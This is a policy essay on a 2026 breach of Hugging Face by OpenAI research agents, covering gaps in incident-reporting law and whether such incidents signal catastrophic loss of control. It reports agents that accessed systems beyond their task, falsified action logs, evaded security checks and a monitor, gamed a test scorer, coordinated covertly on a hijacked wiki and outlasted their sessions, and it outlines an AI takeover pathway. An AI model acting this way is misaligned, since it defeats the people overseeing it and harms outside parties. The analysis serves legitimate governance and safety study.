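The Hugging Face breach appears at least seven times in the OECD monitor. The first entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), appeared on 20 July, before anyone had publicly identified the agents as OpenAI's. Others followed as new details reached the press. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) combined the breach with cases from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the breach and the flooding of a programming site with more than 18,000 messages.

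The same OECD monitor that has seven entries for one breach treats the Observatory's entire July total, more than 300 cases, as one incident. That entry's AI-generated explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, even though the Observatory had said that most of its cases did no significant harm.

These differences are tolerable in an archive, where a reader can open each entry and see what happened. They would matter much more if a government decided to act once incidents passed a certain number. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* lists the rules for grouping events among the definitions such a trigger depends on, and finds that definitions are especially weak for loss-of-control risks.

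## Harm thresholds in reporting laws

California already required AI developers to report a "loss of control" to the state when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. The law covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so the officials did not need to decide whether OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

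### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
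2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A developer has 15 days after discovering such an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only a date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a note of whether the developer was using the model internally. The public doesn't see these reports, but the office must publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

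A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Evading control therefore counts under this definition only if it could contribute to harm on that scale.

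SB 53 never defines "loss of control", and it uses the phrase for harms of very different sizes. The opening findings list it with biological attacks as an example of catastrophic risk, but a single injury is enough in the third kind of incident that developers must report. A developer would have to report an incident in which a frontier model running a delivery robot ignored its operator and broke a pedestrian's arm. It would not have to report one in which an agent ignored its operator and destroyed $900 million of a bank's property, provided the agent did not deceive the developer.

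Legislators added part of the harm requirement late. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the week the bill reached its final form, they had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" as one of a dozen or so changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents.

### Applying SB 53 to the breach

The Hugging Face breach clearly falls outside the first three categories, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents did show two of the three behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and evading their developer's control.

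The fourth category is harder to rule out. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Reports in late August supplied some of the missing evidence. The agents had falsified records of their actions and evaded automated security checks at both companies. They had also read the credentials of the monitoring tool that raised the June alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that, where the agents explained why they falsified records, they were trying to fool the test's scorer, which is not obviously one of the developer's "controls".

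The exception for evaluations in SB 53 probably doesn't help OpenAI. It applies only to the fourth category, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit this sort of deception. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. If an agent had killed someone during the same test, OpenAI would have had to report it under the third category. Two news reports described the exception more broadly than the text does. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting duty as limited to events outside evaluations.

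The remaining question is whether the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, since most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk a little and the breach fell far short of mass harm. But the category doesn't require any harm, and hundreds of agents had attacked a company that nobody told them to attack. Under SB 53, a developer could have justified either reporting the breach or not reporting it, which is a serious weakness in a reporting duty.

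Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts, so the state took its position without the best evidence about deception. Arnold and Llerena object to this kind of circularity. Officials need a report to find out whether agents were deceptive and how dangerous they were, but SB 53 requires the developer to report only if the deception and danger are already serious enough.

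#### Should the duty be so narrow?

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This aim is sensible, because emergency officials don't need reports of ordinary security incidents such as a lost laptop. In this incident, however, the company's own agents were the intruders. Legislators could exclude ordinary incidents without making injury a condition for reporting.

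State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Wiener's two statements are compatible, since SB 53 also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, which could make it useful even if it captures very few incidents. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but, since the breach, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

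Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law provides for an annual review in which a state department recommends changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department doesn't have to consider the definition of "critical safety incident", which excluded the breach.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers, whether or not harm has occurred, to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. In principle, such a summary could have mentioned the message boards that OpenAI's agents were using in May. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company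 has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

Outsiders can't easily check how these reporting rules are working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The European Union's definition

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

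- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third result is the easiest to reach, because an infringement doesn't have to be serious. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an agent that copies customers' records could cause a serious incident without hurting anyone. One of Anthropic's cases, in which Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company, might qualify if some of the users were in Europe. The Hugging Face breach is a weaker candidate because the agents took credentials and only a limited amount of internal data.

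Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also agree to report a cybersecurity breach within five days, and to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights, within 15 days. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the 15 days begin when a company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is far more demanding than the short statement California requires.

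The code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches suggests that a breach can be a serious incident in itself, but the code can't widen the AI Act's definition, which prevails if the two conflict. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission has issued non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the breach, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office in any case.

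#### Unreleased models

Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If the research model falls outside that definition, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report what the model did, however harmful.

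Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, supports a wider duty because it calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But a recital can only help to interpret an article, and "development" may refer to the work companies continue to do on models after releasing them. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the research exclusion for the few agents that ran on a publicly available model.

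The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. Uuk is right about the purpose of the exclusion, which is to exempt laboratory work, and agents running commands on another company's servers are no longer confined to a laboratory. But it would be hard to persuade a court that OpenAI had placed a model on the market when nobody outside the company could use it.

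EU investigations may soon answer the question. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August, after the breach had ended.

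#### The German wiki

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026. They wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers found the posts, and described it as misalignment.

The agents spent weeks doing something OpenAI had not allowed, on someone else's site. But they stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that misbehaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The Commission confirmed receiving it but would not say when OpenAI sent it, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The date matters because Reuters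 had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

OpenAI may therefore have reported two incidents to the EU without being required to, but voluntary reporting has been much less reliable elsewhere. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, then waited a month before emailing a general government inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked.

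### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout had clearly met that definition by the end of November.

No federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts either, but the government began to build a disclosure process in October. That month, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

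The following day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains the guidance's main term, a "super intelligence control incident", as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if an outsider's hidden commands were the main cause. This definition is very close to incident-scale loss of control, and the word "significant" excludes trivial cases.

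| Rule | What a developer reports | Is harm necessary? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Yes, in three of four categories | In force |
| New York and Illinois | Essentially the same | Essentially the same | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Yes, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | In force, but disputed for unreleased models |
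| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | No | Voluntary |

The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident under the federal guidance, and the visa applications look like one too. The guidance doesn't cover the Replit deletion, because that happened to a customer using a finished product. The guidance is voluntary, and it is the only one of these rules that definitely covers the breach.

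### What a harm threshold leaves out

A reporting law is meant to tell officials things they don't already know. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns little that it wouldn't have found out anyway. Requiring harm makes sense in a compensation law, since a court can't award damages without a loss. Emergency services also have to deal first with events that are hurting people.

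The problem is worse for a regulator worried about civilizational-scale loss of control. Aviation regulators can study a crash and make later flights safer, but after a permanent loss of human control, nobody could apply the lessons. Evidence about how AI systems get past their controls therefore has to come from milder events, including ones that hurt nobody. Regulators can't begin to judge how much those events reveal about a catastrophe if developers don't have to report them.

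Under a harm threshold, whether a company must report an incident also depends on luck. If the same agents had attacked a hospital and injured patients, California law would have required OpenAI to report the incident.

Other industries have long collected reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine of these industries and defines an AI incident as an event that caused, or could have caused, real-world harm. The uses it lists for such reports include discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risk.

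If OpenAI had been required to report its agents' late-May internet access within 15 days, it would have sent a report by mid-June, about four weeks before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to write the report and get it approved, so the leaders who later handled the emergency might have learned about the message board in time, even if nobody at a state emergency office had understood the report's importance. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

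"Near miss" has two meanings, however, and a law should specify which it intends. In the EU code, it is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, so the term refers to harm that nearly occurred. The federal guidance applies it to a possible loss of control, defining it as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. When an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get around a network block on 8 May, it came close to a loss of control but not to any obvious harm. The AI Security Institute's exercise was a definite loss of control that nearly caused harm. A regulator concerned with catastrophe needs reports of both kinds of near miss.

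Even near-miss reporting would not detect a gradual handover to obedient AI systems, which might never produce an incident or a near miss.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These two changes matter most. The first would fix a gap in California's law, which already covers internal models but requires harm in most categories. The second would fix a gap in EU law, where the research exclusion could remove the duty to report even severe harm.

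GovAI, an AI governance think tank, also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face case supports this, because OpenAI could set the limits of the METR and Redwood review. An investigator with legal powers would not have needed OpenAI's agreement. Two further proposals, to preserve data and identify more reliably whose agents are responsible, would make such investigations easier.

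The proposal to pilot "safe harbor" arrangements is more difficult. These would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Hoefer explains that companies might want this protection because a report of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. The Commission already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a claimant can still use the facts in the report. An overly generous safe harbor could let a careless company escape liability by reporting promptly. A better version would protect the report itself and leave victims free to prove their case with other evidence.

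GovAI's seventh and last recommendation is to require developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up checks and lessons shared across the industry. Such a requirement would have been useful after the breach. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed, and other companies that train agents may well be making the same mistake.

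Even a well-designed reporting duty depends on companies noticing what their agents do. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the EU code's 15-day deadline starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the time between detecting the tip and telling the police, so the federal guidance is right to recommend tamper-resistant logs as well as prompt reports.

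#### Would regulators drown in reports?

The main objection to broad reporting duties is that regulators would receive more reports than they could read. The EU unit responsible for enforcement had only 36 people when its new powers began, according to The Next Web. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. Models routinely cheat on difficult tests. If every attempt were a reportable near miss, a single developer could send thousands of reports a week, and regulators could easily miss the report of the next Hugging Face breach.

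This is a good argument against a loose definition, but not for a harm threshold. A law could require prompt reports only when an agent enters an outside system without permission or defeats a control that its developer was relying on. The first kind of event seems rare enough that 36 people could read every report. Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs, for example, found three break-ins.

Developers could report lesser events in periodic totals. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise such reports. They would also accept a brief notice first and the details later when an urgent report would distract people from containing an incident. The EU code already lets companies put several similar serious incidents into one report, so OpenAI would not have had to file a separate report for each of the 700 agents that joined the attack.

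The number of loss-of-control incidents depends heavily on the definition. By early August the Loss of Control Observatory had recorded 1,664, most of them too minor for a regulator to need an individual report. California's law had not clearly applied to any of the summer's breakouts. The Hugging Face breach did not count under either set of rules.

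## From present failures to catastrophe: the argument and its premises

The Hugging Face breach convinced many people that humanity is closer to losing control of its future. They usually put their reasoning in a sentence or two, but in full it needs four premises:

1. AI systems now act against what their developers or operators intend.
2. These failures share causes with failures that could end human control of the future.
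3. The causes will persist as AI systems gain ability and permissions.
4. Sooner or later people will fail to correct such a failure, and nobody will be able to reverse the result.

The fourth premise comes close to stating the conclusion, a civilizational-scale loss of control, so the reasons to believe it have to come from the second and third. The first is no longer in serious doubt. METR found that OpenAI's agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and continued with it anyway.

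### An argument that depends on the phrase

A shorter version leaves out the second premise and relies on a phrase instead:

1. AI systems are already causing "loss of control".
2. "Loss of control" would be the end of human self-government.
3. Therefore AI systems are already bringing about the end of human self-government.

"Loss of control" refers to incidents in the first line of the argument and to a civilizational outcome in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The two might be connected, but someone has to explain how.

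Few people would defend the short version written out, but it is easy to slip into over several paragraphs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says in the title of its article *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) that "we are losing control of AI agents". It later warns that loss of control of powerful systems could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and perhaps permanent disempowerment. In between, it gives two reasons for concern: a similar swarm might attack a bank or a hospital, and developers have already trained far more capable systems. Both are good reasons to expect worse incidents, but neither supports the claim about permanent disempowerment, because a country can recover from an attack on its hospitals.

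The argument survives without the phrase, in a weaker form. Something led agents to break into Hugging Face. If the same thing would lead more capable agents to do what people can't undo, and if developers don't remove it, then the breach is evidence that such an outcome is more likely than people had thought. How much more likely depends on the premises. Suppose somebody puts 50% on shared causes, 50% on those causes persisting if they are shared, and 20% on an irreversible failure if they persist. Multiplying the three gives 5%. Somebody who was certain about shared causes and agreed on the rest would get 10%. (These figures are invented, and they leave out catastrophes that involve no incidents at all, such as a handover to obedient systems.)

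### Do small and large failures share causes?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the behaviour in their count of incidents "concerning precursors to more serious scheming". They mean agents that disregard instructions, get round safeguards, lie to users and pursue a goal single-mindedly. But an event could be counted as "scheming-related" because it might be a precursor to scheming, so finding precursors in the count is not independent evidence that small failures lead to large ones. To get such evidence, researchers would have to follow models over time to see whether those with a larger number of minor incidents later had worse ones.

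Stix and colleagues are more cautious. They write that some contained incidents "may be 'canaries in the coal mine'" for grave ones. Miners took canaries underground because carbon monoxide poisons birds sooner than people. A canary's death was a warning only if the gas caused it. Stix and colleagues therefore assume that at least some contained incidents share a cause with grave ones, but they don't specify which.

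The evidence from the summer of 2026 partly counts against a shared cause. In IST's analysis, the agents were trying to complete their task, or to appear to complete it, and had no broader goal. Anthropic agreed about the incidents involving its own models. The models never departed from the exercises they had been given, did not work with other agents, and did not try to hide what they had done. If a catastrophe requires a system that secretly wants lasting influence, the 2026 agents did not meet that requirement.

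METR's findings complicate this. In a sample of 100 agents, nearly all joined the attack to learn about the scorer, but about two-thirds also showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and about a fifth wanted to help other agents. An AI model made these classifications, and METR didn't have time to check them. Some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn something. Others passed on their notes as their runs ended, so the project could continue after the agents that started it had stopped running. One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

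The agents did all this to cheat on a test, and none of it amounts to a plan to take over. But an agent may not need long-term ambitions to cause a catastrophe. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task still has a reason to gain access, get around whatever blocks it and mislead whoever checks its work. If it were capable enough, it could do enormous damage for a trivial purpose. IST's finding is therefore strong evidence that the agents weren't secretly plotting, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would be safe if it were just as single-minded. The finding does matter for whether people could recover, because an agent with no aim beyond its task has no reason to hold on to power once the task is done.

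#### What the causes might be

Nobody has traced the behaviour to its source. METR's review excluded the question of how it arose in training. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case and found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests training wasn't directly rewarding it.

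Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* proposes that the general cause is training models to succeed at tasks, which gives them goals they may pursue in ways nobody intended. This explanation fits OpenAI's discovery that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If the explanation is right, the cause is present at every developer, because they all train models to succeed at tasks.

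Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, puts more weight on the software around the model. That software sends the model a record of what has happened so far, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and repeats. OpenAI reportedly left this loop running for days without anyone checking on it. An unsupervised loop is much easier to fix than a model's goals, and so are the lapses in basic precautions that IST found in all the summer's incidents.

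The second premise is probably right about the first kind of cause, reckless pursuit of success, which could plausibly contribute to a far worse failure whoever was running the system. It is less convincing about missing precautions, because an organisation that runs a power grid or an army may well have them in place. A deliberate takeover would also require a concealed aim that lasts for months or years, which investigators did not find in these agents.

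#### Reading too much into an incident

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute warned against over-reading evidence of scheming. The paper compares research on AI scheming to attempts, mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, to teach apes language. Researchers who were attached to their animals treated striking anecdotes as proof and often lacked proper controls. Summerfield and colleagues saw some of the same habits in work on AI.

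Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept much of the criticism of scheming experiments. They agree that a model may notice a contrived test and that researchers often have no hypothesis to test. A model that can scheme when prompted may have no inclination to do so otherwise, and no experiment can establish how common scheming is in the world.

The events of 2026 answer some of these objections, because nobody designed those tests to provoke attacks on outsiders. According to IST, Summerfield's own institute described its August case as the first in which risks from autonomy and deception had appeared clearly in a real-world setting without specific prompting. The warning about interpretation still applies, including to reassuring interpretations. Anthropic at first accepted Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation. It later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from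 the incident without what had come before, a kind of comparison the ape researchers had often neglected. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This difference is better evidence of biased reasoning than any quotation from the original run.

### Do minor accidents predict disasters?

Safety engineers have argued about a premise like the second one for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported from accident records that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. He believed that the same causes produced all of them. Generations of managers concluded that preventing the small accidents would also prevent the big ones.

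Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele replied that nobody could find Heinrich's original records, and that the worst accidents often have different causes from minor ones. A standard example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people after a tower overfilled with fuel. An inquiry led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, found that BP had relied too heavily on its personal injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. Handrails and hard hats can lower that rate without making such an explosion less likely.

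However, Texas City also had precursors. In the preceding decade, the equipment involved had released flammable vapour several times without an explosion. Those releases barely affected the injury statistics, but they had much the same causes as the disaster. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared near misses and accidents on Britain's railways and found qualified support for Heinrich's idea that the two share causes.

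A small event is informative about a large one if it begins the same process but stops early. Many of the roughly 1,600 incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory has recorded do not seem to be of this kind. A chatbot that invents a ticket number has misled a customer, but it has not begun to seize control. OpenAI's agents, however, found a new way to communicate two days after staff had closed the old one. An active takeover would consist of this kind of resistance to correction on a much larger scale. A developer could halve its number of incidents by making chatbots more honest about ticket numbers, yet do nothing about agents that get around fixes.

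### Will the causes persist?

In the well-known 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea that AI is something like a separate species. They compared it to electricity and the internet and called it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They thought keeping control would not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply written before the July disclosures, oliviahelens suggested that the essay was popular mainly because people wanted it to be true, and called for urgent work on governance and alignment.

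The disclosures changed part of the argument. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now write that controlling agents is an unsolved problem, and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in controlling them.

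They still see the incidents mainly as a security problem, and argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would rather identify the specific harms it could do, such as a cyberattack or the release of a disease, and build defences against each. They think developers would achieve more by spending extra money on control, which limits what an agent can do whatever its aims, than on alignment, which tries to give it the right aims.

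On this view, the third premise is largely a prediction about what companies will do. If they adopt existing methods and pay for better ones, the causes of the summer's incidents may not persist. Their record so far is mixed. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after finding that agents had broken into its package service. But 80,000 Hours reports that by late August the company had locked away the research model's weights and put its largest planned training run on hold.

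Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers doubted security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan would partly agree, since they also want new research, tools that companies can easily use, and changes in how companies are run.

#### Evidence from newer models

Anthropic has some direct evidence on persistence. It built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also generally become less common across Anthropic's production models, and more alignment training reduced it further.

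This is evidence against the simplest version of the third premise, that greater ability always brings more misbehaviour. But 30% is still a high rate, and use can grow faster than the rate falls. If developers put agents in such situations three times as often, a 30% rate would produce more harmful actions than an 80% rate did before. Anthropic is also cautious about what the experiment shows, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

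#### Would people notice in time?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and it reacted fiercely. They argue that if AI keeps developing this way, people will have many chances to correct it before a failure becomes irreversible.

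People can only learn from the failures they discover, and Verma notes more generally that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. An agent that hid well would be missing from the evidence, so the known cases will tend to involve clumsy agents, however many skilful ones there are. Even clumsy agents can go unnoticed for a while, and the public didn't hear about the German wiki for months.

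Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the breach, draws a far more alarming conclusion from it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she compares the breach with the typical cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test to make it pass. In the breach, agents operated on a larger scale, cooperated more, pursued more ambitious aims for longer, and were more deceptive. She writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that after another jump of that size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this by about the end of February 2027.

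From there Cotra describes a possible route to catastrophe. The hidden agents recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively run it and control how future models develop. By then governments and armies may depend on those models. She presents this as plausible, not as a forecast for 2027, and her six-month estimate covers only the first step.

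"More than 50% of the way" is a distance on a scale that nobody has defined, not a probability. Two points are also too few to show a trend, and cheating on a test and attacking a company may lie close together on that scale, with a much harder stretch still to come. Hiding from a scorer for a few days, for example, is very different from hiding for a year from investigators who are actively looking. But Cotra identifies the central disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan, which is about concealment. She thinks the agents could easily have covered their tracks better if they had been trying to fool people, and that future ones might. The continuity hypothesis depends on people getting better at detection faster than agents get better at concealment, and there is little evidence yet on whether they are.

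### Will correction fail for good?

Stix and colleagues defend something close to the fourth premise. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable AI systems into critical work, with wider permissions, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". In that state, some systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a grave loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. Misalignment could be the trigger. Even if researchers solved alignment, an ordinary malfunction could trigger it, because nobody can guarantee in advance that none will occur. They therefore think society is highly likely to face such a threat eventually, and conclude that people would then have to keep preventing the loss of control indefinitely.

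Their conclusion is weaker than the fourth premise because people can face a threat and still stop it. It is also weaker because it covers events that people could contain with great difficulty, such as a long failure of critical infrastructure. Such an event would be terrible, but humanity could still choose what to do next.

A constant risk, repeated for long enough, eventually comes true. A 1% chance every year adds up to 63% over a century. But if people learn from each failure and halve the risk every year, a risk that starts at 1% never adds up to more than 2%. (These figures are illustrative.) Repetition alone therefore does not close the gap, and the fourth premise depends on the third. Correction is likely to fail eventually if the causes persist, but it may never fail if people remove them quickly enough.

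After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex technological systems produce "normal accidents", which even flawless management can't prevent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, applies his idea to the Hugging Face breach. The comparison works well because a package service, a batch of impossible tasks and a model trained to be persistent were each fairly harmless until they came together.

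Perrow's theory is a reason to expect more control failures, but not an irreversible one, since engineers cleaned up after Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry carried on. A failure is irreversible only if something stops people from trying again. AI systems might successfully resist removal, or people might depend on them too much to switch them off. None of the 2026 incidents came close to either condition. OpenAI could end its test runs, and nobody outside the company needed them to continue.

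### Do contained incidents show that control works?

Optimists can use the same incidents to argue the opposite. None of the more than 1,600 recorded so far has been a catastrophe, so perhaps people are good at keeping control.

Statisticians use the rule of three for such records. If something has not happened in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance in each trial is below about 3/n. Let p be the chance that a single incident turns into a catastrophe. The chance of 1,600 incidents without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^1600, which is 5% when p is about 3/1,600, or 0.19%. If p were higher, the chance of such a record would be below 5%.

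Even a small chance of catastrophe per incident matters when many incidents are still to come. At 300 a month, roughly the figure for July 2026, there would be 36,000 in ten years. If each had a 0.19% chance of becoming a catastrophe, about 67 of them would. Even if the chance per incident were 1.4 in a million, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 5%. Establishing that low a chance per incident would take more than two million incidents without a catastrophe, or about 600 years at the same rate. These figures are illustrative. The true chance per incident could be zero, but the record so far is not enough to distinguish zero from an alarming level.

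The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent, but AI agents often aren't. Thousands of agents can be copies of one model, with the same flaws. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising while agents work may be correlated across copies. At Hugging Face, more than nine in ten of the agents then on the message board soon joined the attack. Suppose that the 1,600 incidents came from 30 models, and that all copies of a model would behave alike in a crisis. That would leave only 30 independent trials and raise the limit from 0.19% to about 10%.

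The incidents would also have to resemble one another and those still to come, so the optimists must assume something very similar to the second premise. If a chatbot's invented ticket number has nothing in common with the causes of a catastrophe, then getting through a thousand such cases proves nothing about catastrophes. It is inconsistent to dismiss small incidents as irrelevant when they look alarming but count them as successes when they end well.

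#### Why the incidents ended
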